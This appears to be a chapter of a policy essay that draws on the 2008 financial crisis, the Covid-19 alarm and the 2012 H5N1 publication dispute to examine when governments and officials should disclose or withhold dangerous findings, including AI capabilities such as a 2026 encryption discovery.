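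Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, had told the head of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) about the rescue plan on Thursday, before the meeting. On Friday the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, warned Paulson that Barclays must not take on too much risk. But the FSA said it heard about the guarantee only on Saturday night. Baxter countered that Barclays must have expected the guarantee because of the Bear Stearns precedent. At about 9:45 on Sunday morning, Paulson told Lehman's president that the FSA had turned the deal down, according to CNNMoney's *The last days of Lehman* (2008).

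An earlier request would probably have been refused too. Darling later said he had vetoed the sale because British taxpayers could have ended up paying for an American bank. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that John Gieve, at the Bank of England, thought the idea was "crackers". But a refusal on Thursday would have given officials three more days to prepare for a bankruptcy.

Officials could have used the time. When Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September, the New York Fed was surprised to learn that Lehman's London business depended on cash from New York. Officials had also concentrated on a single firm. At the Friday meeting, the head of Citigroup had asked whether they would discuss AIG, a giant insurer, and Geithner had replied, "Let's focus on Lehman." By Tuesday AIG needed a rescue loan from the Federal Reserve.

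The press had reported the meeting by Saturday, but the bankers' estimates of Lehman's losses were still private. By that morning, John Thain of Merrill Lynch had concluded from the estimates that the gap in Lehman's accounts was larger than the group would fill, and that Merrill would be the next to fail. He called Bank of America's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, and by Sunday they had agreed on a sale. If officials had published the estimates, lenders might have abandoned Merrill before Thain could find a buyer.

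### The briefing of Congress on 18 September

Members of Congress knew much less than the bankers. The Washington Times (2008) reported that House Republican leader John Boehner complained on Thursday 18 September that lawmakers lacked the information they needed, after the White House called off plans to send a speaker to a closed briefing. That evening, Paulson, Cox and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke met more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties for nearly 90 minutes in House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office, according to *Bush admin briefs Congress leaders on Wall St plan* (Drawbaugh and Cowan).

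Bernanke described what the crisis could do to the economy, and at first nobody spoke. "When you listened to him describe it you gulped," Senator Charles Schumer said in a news report quoted in National Review's *Just How Close Were We to a Total Meltdown?*. The officials asked for power to buy the assets that banks could no longer sell. Paulson and Representative Barney Frank outlined the request to reporters immediately afterwards, and a statement from Nancy Pelosi's office the next day, *Pelosi on Financial Crisis* (2008), confirmed it. The public learned of the request almost at once, but heard about Bernanke's forecast mainly through lawmakers' descriptions of how frightening it was.

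On Saturday Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal for up to $700 billion. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell by about 7 percent that day. Congress passed the law on 3 October. The private briefing had helped persuade the leaders, but most members had not attended it and had to defend an unpopular vote to constituents who had not heard the argument either.

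Swagel (2009), a Treasury economist during the crisis, wrote that Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis had arrived, and by then it might be too late to prevent it. Officials who want money or new powers because of an AI capability have a harder task, since they have to ask before anyone knows of any harm.

### Who may trade after a closed briefing

People at both September meetings learned facts that could have moved share prices, which lawyers call material non-public information. In US law a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Suppose officials tell a banker that a rival has a one in five chance of failing by Monday, which would make its shares worthless. If the share price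 does not reflect that risk, the shares are worth about 20 percent less than their price, so the information is material even though the rival will probably survive.

Few officials know such facts, and those who do work under ethics rules. A closed briefing passes the facts to people who own shares or run trading businesses, while everyone else keeps trading at prices that don't yet reflect them. It isn't always obvious whether someone who was briefed would gain by buying or by selling. Lawmakers who left Pelosi's office had heard a terrible forecast and a plan for a huge rescue, and US shares rose by about 3 percent the next day.

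To prove insider trading in the United States, prosecutors generally have to show that the trader broke a duty of trust, such as an executive's duty to shareholders, or used a tip from someone who had. In 2008 it was unclear whether members of Congress owed anyone such a duty. In November 2011 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Representative Spencer Bachus had attended the September 2008 briefing and the next day had bet that share prices would fall. Bachus denied using private information, and congressional ethics investigators found no evidence that he had broken insider trading rules.

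The report helped push Congress into passing the STOCK Act in April 2012. The Act states that members and their staff owe a duty of trust to Congress, the government and the public, so the ordinary ban on insider trading applies to them. It also covers officials in the executive branch and the courts. Members and senior officials must disclose most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. These disclosures don't reveal what the seller knew, and they may appear long after the news has reached the market. The Constitution also bars prosecutors from using lawmakers' legislative work against them in court. Senators' share sales after private briefings on Covid-19 tested the Act in 2020.

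Companies have a separate rule, the SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), in force since 2000. A listed company that deliberately gives important information to investors or analysts must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours. The company may still share the information privately with people who agree to keep it confidential or already have a duty to do so, such as its lawyers.

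Regulation FD does not apply to government officials. In July 2008 Paulson told a private gathering of hedge fund managers how the government might take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both companies' shares were rallying, and Fannie Mae's had nearly doubled in four days, according to Financial Advisor's *How Paulson Gave Hedge Funds Advance Word of Fannie Mae Rescue*. The government took control of both companies seven weeks later, and the shares lost most of their value. There is no public evidence that anyone at the gathering traded on what Paulson said. But he had no need to tell them, because they could do nothing to help Fannie Mae. It is much easier to defend giving private information to a bank chief who needs it in order to act than to somebody who can only respond by trading.

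### Six central banks cut rates together

At 7 am in Washington on 8 October 2008, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced coordinated interest rate cuts in a joint statement. The same text appears in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) and the ECB's *Monetary policy decisions* (2008). Japan's central bank expressed support without cutting, and China's made a smaller cut later that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Seven Major Central Banks Cut Interest Rates* (2008).

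Because the central banks announced their cuts simultaneously, traders in one country had no head start over those in another, and each bank could cut rates without looking as if its own economy was in unusual trouble. The plan surprised investors even though several institutions knew of it. It helped that the banks were already in constant contact and that each could set its own rate. The Lehman sale, by contrast, depended on Britain making an exception to its own rules to allow a promise that the FSA said it had first heard of the night before.

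Good coordination did not calm the markets. The Washington Times (2008) reported that US share indexes fell again that day despite the Federal Reserve's half-point interest rate cut. Investors feared that banks would fail, and slightly cheaper borrowing did little to ease that fear.

### Nine banks at the Treasury on 13 October

Paulson changed his plan within two weeks of getting the $700 billion. Buying bad assets would take too long, so the Treasury would put capital into banks by buying their shares. On Sunday 12 October he phoned nine chief executives to ask them to come to Washington the next day. Their institutions held about three quarters of the assets of US-owned banks, according to SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the rescue fund's inspector general.

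The meeting began at 3 pm. Paulson, Bernanke, Geithner and other regulators asked all nine banks to accept public capital for the "good of the country". They offered $125 billion in total and set each bank's share largely by formula. Paulson's draft notes included a warning for anyone who hesitated: "your regulator will require it anyway". The Treasury had set aside nine private offices so that the executives could call their boards. All nine had signed by 6:25 pm.

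Officials wanted every bank to take the money so that nobody could tell which ones needed it. If only the weak banks had accepted, investors would have treated acceptance as a sign of trouble. Paulson told the auditors he had feared that one of the nine banks might fail, and that he knew of no independent assessment of their condition at the time.

The Treasury announced the investments the next day, and Paulson called the nine banks "healthy institutions". SIGTARP criticised the description. It did not want officials to reveal which banks were weak, but argued that false reassurance would damage trust in the government when the truth came out. The Federal Reserve agreed that transparency was important. The Treasury answered that any review should take account of the unprecedented circumstances. SIGTARP has the better case, because Paulson could truthfully have called the banks essential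 to the financial system without revealing which were weak.

By 28 October eight of the nine had received $115 billion, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. No big American bank collapsed in the weeks that followed, but the capital can't be the whole explanation, because the government had also begun guaranteeing banks' new debt on 14 October. Citigroup and Bank of America soon needed another $20 billion each. The head of the OCC, the national bank regulator, later said in a speech that the first injections had achieved only temporary stability (OCC, 2010).

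Bank of America's second rescue also shows why officials sometimes avoid putting promises in writing. In December 2008 Lewis learned that Merrill Lynch's losses were far worse than he had expected and considered abandoning the purchase. Paulson and Bernanke pressed him to continue and told him the government would help. Lewis wanted a letter to show his board. Paulson refused, partly because the government had not settled the terms and partly because a written promise would have been a "disclosable event", which the bank would have had to report to investors. Merrill lost $15.3 billion that quarter, and the public learned of the losses and the rescue only in January.

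SIGTARP found no sign that officials had told Lewis to hide the losses. But the delay was expensive for the bank, which in 2012 agreed to pay $2.4 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors who said it had misled them about the purchase. When officials ask a company to act on a confidential assurance, the company bears most of the legal risk.

### The stress tests of spring 2009

In February 2009 the Treasury announced that supervisors would test the 19 largest US bank holding companies. The supervisors estimated how much each would lose by the end of 2010 in a recession worse than forecasters expected, and whether it would have enough capital left. For example, a hypothetical bank might have $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets and $6 billion of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. If it lost $9 billion and earned $5 billion, it would have $2 billion of equity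 left, or 2 percent of those assets. The supervisors required 4 percent, so the bank would have to raise another $2 billion.

Supervisors normally keep examination results secret. This time they published the results for every bank because they believed more clarity would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They had already published their method on 24 April, so outsiders could judge whether the test was hard enough. The test assumed that the banks would lose 9.1 percent of the value of their loans over two years, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s.

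The Federal Reserve (2009) released the results at 5 pm on 7 May, after the New York stock market had closed. The 19 banks could lose $600 billion between them. Nine had enough capital, and ten were short by a total of $185 billion as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, other changes to their capital and better earnings since then had reduced the shortfall to $74.6 billion. Bank of America needed the most new capital, $33.9 billion, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs needed none.

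The ten banks that fell short each had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. If private investors would not provide the money, a bank could apply to the Treasury. By November the ten banks had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion, according to a notice from the Dallas Fed (2009).

*The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, by Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, provides the best evidence on how investors reacted. It compared the banks' share prices around each announcement with the prices a statistical model predicted. Before the results came out, investors had largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Afterwards, the shares of the ten weaker banks rose relative to those of the other nine, apparently because the capital gaps were smaller than investors had feared. After adjusting for investors'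 expectations, the paper found that banks with larger gaps did worse, as would be expected if the figures were new information.

The same ten banks had also gained in late February, when Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks, and the Treasury published its terms for supplying capital. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) concluded that both announcements informed the market. So part of the recovery came from investors learning what the government would do with a weak bank, rather than how weak the bank was.

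Bernanke called the test "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis" in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2013). He was judging his own work, and Morgan also worked for the Fed, as an economist at its New York bank. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, which compares stress tests run during crises, also found that publishing the results reversed a two-year slide in confidence in US banks. But bank shares had begun to recover in March, two months before the results, so the test cannot explain the whole recovery. The daily comparison by Morgan and colleagues is more convincing because it separates weak banks from strong ones on the days the news arrived.

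Investors do not always learn much from stress tests. Heitz and Wheeler note in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures* that studies found mixed results on how informative American and European announcements were. In the best-known failure, Europe's 2010 test, Ireland's two largest banks passed in July. By November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks, so investors had little reason to trust a passing result afterwards.

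### When secrecy helps and when detail helps

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) presents a model that helps to explain why officials hid the weak banks in October and named them in May. In the model, if the government says nothing, investors can't tell good banks from bad ones and demand high returns from all of them, much as buyers who can't spot a faulty used car (a "lemon") offer low prices for every car. If the government reveals which banks are bad, it may set off runs on them. A government with enough money to support the weak banks can reveal more, and may spend less overall as a result.

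This fits the American episodes fairly well. In the first half of October 2008, the Treasury had only just obtained its bailout money, and officials had not properly examined the nine banks. Naming the one Paulson feared for could have caused it to fail within days. By May 2009, supervisors had spent about ten weeks examining the banks' figures, and the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own. Investors already suspected the ten banks that were found to need capital, so publishing the results revealed little that was dangerous and removed some exaggerated fears.

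Lehman differed from both. Investors already doubted its figures, so secrecy could not protect it for long. An honest estimate of its losses would not have saved it either, because nobody had agreed to cover them. For a firm in that position, secrecy is useful for the few days it takes to find a buyer or prepare for failure, as it was for Merrill. Officials gain little by keeping the secret longer, and they need to use those days to ask everyone who must consent to the rescue.

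Credible detail therefore works best when people already know that something is wrong, a competent outsider has measured the problem, and weak organisations can get help. At the time of the encryption warning of December 2026, people already knew that something was wrong, but no competent outsider had publicly measured the problem. Some help was available because replacement standards existed, but many organisations lacked the staff to install them.

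The comparison is limited because, unlike a bank's capital shortfall, a published list of banks that still use a weak algorithm would help hackers choose targets. A regulator could still test every large bank's progress in replacing its encryption and publish the industry total immediately. It could give each bank its own result privately, then publish the names after a deadline that leaves time for repairs.

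## The Covid-19 alarm of 2020

The International Health Regulations set out when a government must warn others about a disease outbreak. No binding international rule does this for a failing bank or a dangerous AI capability. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. In December 2019, WHO heard about Covid-19 within a day or so of the first local alert. It took another month to sound its strongest alarm, and most governments then waited until March to act.

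### How the regulations work

Each country keeps an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When doctors report something strange, national officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

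If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, must always be reported.

The 24 hours begin only when officials have finished assessing the event. Officials should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but the regulations set that limit in an annex on the abilities each country should develop. The United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia later proposed adding it to the duty to notify, according to a list of proposed amendments from WHO (2023). The final text did not include this change, so a country can still delay its report by assessing slowly.

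WHO shares what it learns in stages. It confidentially sends other governments the facts they need, but generally withholds a country's own notification until a further condition is met, such as confirmed international spread. It may also inform the public if the news is already public and people need a reliable account.

WHO can act on press reports or a tip from another country without waiting for the affected government to come forward. It can ask that government to verify the information, and the government then has 24 hours to reply. *What went wrong in the global governance of covid-19?* cites this power in response to the complaint that the regulations belong to an analogue era. The world first heard of Ebola, Zika and Covid-19 through digital monitoring systems.

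The alarm is formally called a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one after hearing from an emergency committee of outside experts. The affected country may argue its case to the committee but can't postpone the meeting. Any recommendations that follow are voluntary.

### From 31 December to 30 January

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later reviewed the world's reaction at WHO's request. Its final report, *COVID-19* (2021), lists three ways WHO heard about the outbreak on 31 December, none of them a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency asked about the press reports, a monitoring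 system picked up a machine translation, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin about 27 cases.

Chinese officials briefed WHO on 3 January, the day it formally asked them to verify the reports, and described 44 cases. Whether China broke the 24-hour rule depends on when its officials finished their assessment, which the Panel did not establish. The Panel said it was not trying to assign blame, but Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University, complained that it "fails to call out bad actors like China", according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*.

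WHO alerted all governments on 5 January and published its first notice the same day. Scientists in Wuhan had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence became public until 11 January. Laboratories abroad could then test for the virus themselves, and Thailand confirmed a case two days later.

The most important open question was whether the virus could spread from person to person. WHO advised that this was possible. The Panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume that it did, given what doctors know about new respiratory viruses. Chinese experts confirmed person-to-person spread on television on 20 January.

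The emergency committee met by teleconference on 22 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said that half the members wanted to, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the members back the next day, after Wuhan had announced that it was closing its transport links. They heard of 557 confirmed cases in China and 17 deaths, and remained divided. Several thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of such a declaration, WHO (2020) reported, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

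After flying to China, Tedros reconvened the committee on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as a week earlier, although more testing probably explains part of the rise. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reported 83 cases in 18 other countries. This time the members agreed, and Tedros declared the emergency. The committee advised against restricting travel or trade.

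### The eight days and the lost month

The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. In its interim *Second report on progress* (2021), it had questioned why the committee did not meet until the third week of January. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* described the result as the loss of "another critical week".

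If infections double every five days, for example, an eight-day delay triples them. But most governments did little for almost six weeks after the declaration, and at the same growth rate that delay multiplies infections by nearly 300. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". An earlier declaration would probably have changed little on its own, because governments would have been just as free to ignore it.

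Many governments began to act only around 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations at the time. The highest alert WHO could issue was the emergency it had declared on 30 January, but evidently few people outside public health had understood that.

The Panel offered two explanations for the inaction: governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The regulations gave them little reason to act sooner, since they do not require any specific action after a declaration. The Panel wanted WHO to follow any future declaration with same-day instructions on who should do what. Some countries in East and South-East Asia already had such plans because of SARS, and they did much better.

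### Would more levels have helped?

A middle alert level would have given the divided committee something to agree on in January. Supporters also hoped that governments would report outbreaks sooner if the first alert level did not provoke travel bans. A separate committee reviewing the regulations for WHO considered and rejected the idea in 2021, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021). The reviewers doubted that countries that ignored the top level would respond to a lower one. A middle level might also mislead people about an outbreak that was still regional but already needed the world's attention. The reviewers preferred a plain warning notice that told countries how to stop an event from becoming a crisis.

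In 2009 WHO used a graded alarm for influenza, with six phases based on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people. WHO therefore declared the top phase that June for a pandemic that proved mild for most patients, and critics accused it of exaggerating. The United States had introduced a graded alarm for terrorism, with five colours, after the attacks of September 2001. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and ordinary people could rarely learn from it what to do differently. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a threat, give advice and expire on a set date.

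In 2024 governments added a level to the health regulations above the existing alarm. The new level, a "pandemic emergency", is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease. It must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting society or the economy, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require rapid coordinated action by governments. With this level, WHO could have said officially in February 2020 what it said informally on 11 March. It wouldn't have helped the committee on 22 January, whose members wanted a milder alarm. Governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" that would have met that need.

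The amendments took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States had begun the amendment process, as Burci (2026) points out in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, but its new government rejected the amendments in July 2025. Ten other countries also rejected them. Seven of the eleven said they only needed time for parliamentary approval, whereas the United States objected on grounds of sovereignty. South Centre (2025), which represents developing countries, replied that the changes give WHO no new powers. That is a fair reading, because WHO's recommendations are still voluntary. Countries also still face no penalty for failing to notify WHO. The new committee that oversees the regulations must be "non-punitive", although the United States and the EU had originally wanted something stronger.

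The older text, including the 24-hour duty, still applied to the United States after the rejection. But the country left WHO in January 2026, so how reliably it will report in future is uncertain.

### Classified meetings in Washington

The regulations cover what governments tell one another. Inside their own countries, officials chose for themselves whom to brief.

On 11 March 2020 Reuters reported that the White House had ordered the US health department to treat its top-level coronavirus meetings as classified. Four officials said that dozens of discussions had taken place in a secure room since mid-January, covering subjects such as infection numbers, quarantines and travel restrictions. Government experts without security clearances could not attend, and one official said that this had excluded "some very critical people". Officials had heard that the secrecy was related to China, but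 one suspected that the real purpose was to keep attendance low and prevent leaks. A spokesman for the National Security Council said in response that the council had insisted on transparency from the first day.

The officials were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much expertise the meetings lost. Intelligence about China could have justified closing part of a meeting, but it is a poor reason to classify a discussion of quarantine, which doctors, airports and local health departments have to carry out. The organisers could have covered the intelligence first, in a short session for people with clearances, and then let everyone else in. The same arrangement would suit a meeting about an AI finding.

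### The senators who sold shares

On 24 January 2020 health officials briefed US senators privately about the virus. Senator Kelly Loeffler and her husband, who ran the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, began selling shares that day and sold between about $1.3 million and $3.1 million worth over three weeks. Loeffler said outside advisers had made the trades without consulting her. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and received other private reports, sold up to $1.7 million of shares on 13 February. US shares began to fall a week later and had lost about a third of their value by late March.

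The Justice Department investigated both of them and two other senators, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein, and charged nobody. It closed three of the cases in May 2020 and Burr's in January 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended its investigation of Burr two years later without taking action. An FBI agent had estimated that Burr avoided at least $87,000 in losses by selling. Burr said he had relied on public news, particularly reports from Asia on the business channel CNBC.

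That defence is hard to disprove. Wuhan was already under lockdown when the senators met, and any investor could have read about it and sold. Even under the STOCK Act, a prosecutor must show which important fact the seller learned in private. A record of each briefing would help, but it would be simpler to bar everyone who attends from trading for a few weeks, whatever they already knew. The ban would sometimes hurt innocent people, who might be unable to sell while their savings fell, but they would know about it before they attended.

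### Britain's secret advisers

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first discussed the virus on 22 January 2020, the day WHO's committee first met. Ministers said repeatedly that they were following the science, but the public did not know who was advising them or what the advice was. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament in April that SAGE was keeping its members' names private on the advice of a government security agency. Later that month the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The government published most of the names on 4 May and a first large set of minutes on 29 May.

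The secrecy had some justification. SAGE also advises on emergencies such as terrorist attacks, and scientists may speak more freely when nobody will quote them. Several advisers received threats and abuse once they became well known.

Secrecy also kept useful critics away. According to its minutes of 13 March, SAGE was "unanimous that measures seeking to completely suppress spread" of the virus would cause a second peak. Outside scientists could have replied that suppression buys time for testing and vaccines, and that South Korea was already bringing its outbreak under control. But they could not read the minutes until eleven weeks later, long after the government had changed course and imposed a lockdown. The prediction was reasonable, since Britain did have a second peak, but it was a doubtful reason not to suppress the first.

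The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found similar problems in the advice ministers received before the pandemic. Its first report, published in July 2024, said that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and that advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent. It blamed "groupthink" for part of the country's poor preparation.

The second report, in November 2025, praised SAGE for giving high-quality advice very quickly, but said that the government had not told the scientists clearly what its aims were. Like the Panel, Hallett called February 2020 a lost month. According to modelling she cited, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The inquiry recommended recruiting SAGE's experts more openly and routinely publishing technical advice and minutes in an emergency, with exceptions for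 matters such as national security.

The inquiry put most of the blame on slow decisions, so secrecy was probably a lesser fault. Publishing the minutes in February would have let other scientists and Parliament ask why ministers weren't acting, though it would not have forced ministers to act.

### Could governments agree to report AI findings?

The four questions in the health regulations would suit an AI finding quite well. The encryption discovery of 2026 was unexpected, its effects could be serious, and the same algorithms are in use in every country. Officials could have answered yes to three of the questions without settling how practical the attack was. Requiring two yes answers out of four is also a sensible response to the complaint that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague, because no single definition decides the result.

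A government that stayed silent about an AI capability would be much harder to catch than one that hid an outbreak. WHO learned of Covid-19 from a news article, and Thailand found a case in a traveller from Wuhan. A capability inside an unreleased model produces no cases for other countries to detect. They would hear of it through a leak, a company that talked about it, or a rival that made the same discovery months later.

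Other countries would also struggle to check what they were told. Any competent laboratory could confirm a Covid-19 case using the virus's genome, but no neutral laboratory can do the same for an AI finding. If the finding were an attack on encryption, other countries could choose a test key and ask the discoverer to break it, which would prove that the attack works without revealing how. The test would fail if the attack were real but still too expensive to carry out, which may have been the situation in December.

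A government gains nothing from an outbreak on its territory, but it may see an AI finding as an advantage, especially if the finding helps its spies. It would then have little reason to tell other countries.

Governments had strong reasons to hide outbreaks too, and they still agreed to rules. A plague outbreak in Surat in 1994 cost India an estimated $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. China concealed the extent of SARS for months in 2002 and 2003, yet it accepted the new regulations two years later. By then news of outbreaks was spreading online, so concealment was less likely to succeed. In return, WHO would also help governments and discourage needless restrictions on their trade.

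That bargain has worked badly. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The Panel had warned that health officials see only downsides in drawing attention to an outbreak. A government might likewise expect that if it reported on one of its AI companies, other countries would ban the company's products.

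The history of health rules shows that countries can reach an agreement even when they have a motive for secrecy. But a hidden outbreak usually gets worse at home, which eventually gives a government its own reason to ask for help, whereas a hidden code-breaking method can remain useful for years. The stronger reason for hope is that the countries best placed to find such methods also depend on the encryption those methods weaken. The United States could not protect its own networks in December without alerting everyone else.

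Nuclear accidents may be the closer precedent. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments agreed on a convention requiring countries to report reactor accidents that could affect their neighbours. It covers both military and civilian reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

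An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for discoveries made by intelligence agencies. When a company finds a threat to shared systems, the agreement could still require governments to report the threat without disclosing the method. This rule would have been easy to apply to Claude Mythos, since Anthropic announced the model itself. The encryption findings also came from companies, but the US government would probably have tried to claim the exception as soon as the NSA became involved.

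## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to report a dangerous discovery but leave out how to repeat it. Officials meant to send the missing details privately to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a workable way to do that, and by the end of June 2012 both journals had published the methods.

### Two laboratories and a request

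H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it by 2011 had died. Nobody was sure that it could adapt to spread easily between mammals until that year, when two teams showed that it could. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu somewhat as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

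Fouchier described his result at a scientific meeting in Malta that September but reportedly declined to list the exact genetic changes, according to *Avian Flu* (2012), a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether publication was safe. Its members unanimously advised the journals to print the conclusions, so that governments could prepare for a pandemic, but leave out the details that would let somebody make the virus. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013), they called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

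The health department agreed, but it could only ask the journals to omit the details. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) promised a system of "secure access" for people with a legitimate need. Fouchier's team disagreed with the request but sent *Science* a revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

### Who could have the full text?

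A laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt that tests dead poultry could use the details to watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and raise the alarm early. This made it hard to decide who should receive them. A short list would have left out many of the laboratories closest to a possible outbreak, but the details would probably have leaked before long if those laboratories had been included.

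On 16 and 17 February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and edited papers under tight security. According to the meeting's report, they discussed what a laboratory would have to show to get the full papers, which organisation would decide, how to deliver the text and whether recipients would keep it confidential, but they found no practical answers. They also noted that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details.

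The law was another obstacle, making it simpler to publish the papers in full than to share the details with only a hundred chosen laboratories. American export rules generally exempt research that its authors are free to publish. Once authors agree to keep part of it confidential, the exemption may no longer apply, and emailing that part to a laboratory in Hanoi could require a licence. Anyone could also request a federal agency's copy under freedom of information law, and officials would need a legal exemption to refuse. Classifying the papers would have provided one, but it would also have shut out most of the foreign scientists the plan was meant to help.

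The Geneva group preferred full publication after a delay, during which experts would review laboratory safety and explain the research to the public. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the only participants who opposed full publication were Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute.

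Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the heavy presence of scientists and WHO's wish to protect a new agreement on sharing flu viruses probably tilted the meeting against restrictions. He has a point, since the two researchers whose papers were in dispute took part. But even Keim and Fauci accepted that nobody could set up restricted sharing quickly. Sandman also thought the argument over publication had distracted people from the papers' main warning, that a natural H5N1 pandemic was possible.

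### The board changes its mind

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised papers and hear a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority believed that the revised papers would not soon help anyone do harm, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding health information and become less willing to cooperate. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would give an attacker immediate help. They doubted that health officials would gain much from it soon, since existing surveillance could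 not detect a fast-spreading virus before it had spread.

The dissenters had the better argument about the immediate benefits, which even the majority called only possible. Outsiders can't easily judge the danger, because the board relied partly on classified and unpublished evidence. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. NIH denied this.

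The members also had fewer options than in December. There was no system for sharing the details with selected readers, so an edited paper would have withheld the details from poultry laboratories as well as from attackers. Both the majority and the minority urged the government to create such a system for future cases.

### An export licence for a scientific paper

The Dutch government held that Fouchier's methods fell under European controls on exports with possible military uses, so he needed a licence to send his revised paper to *Science* in Washington. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research and at first planned to send the paper without a licence. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April.

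Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether the Dutch government could require an export licence to send such a paper abroad. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court overturned the ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving the question unsettled. A researcher with a similar paper would still have good reason to ask a lawyer before sending it to a foreign journal.

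*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, but a secret weapons programme would probably not disclose its sources.

On 20 January, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments intended to make H5N1 spread more easily and on work with the viruses already altered. The pause lasted a year, until forty researchers declared it over in January 2013, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*, though those with American funding had to wait for new US rules. The flu researchers had at least announced the pause themselves and stated its scope and end date, whereas the public learned of the AI companies' 2026 pause on cryptography research from the press, and nobody has published an end date for it.

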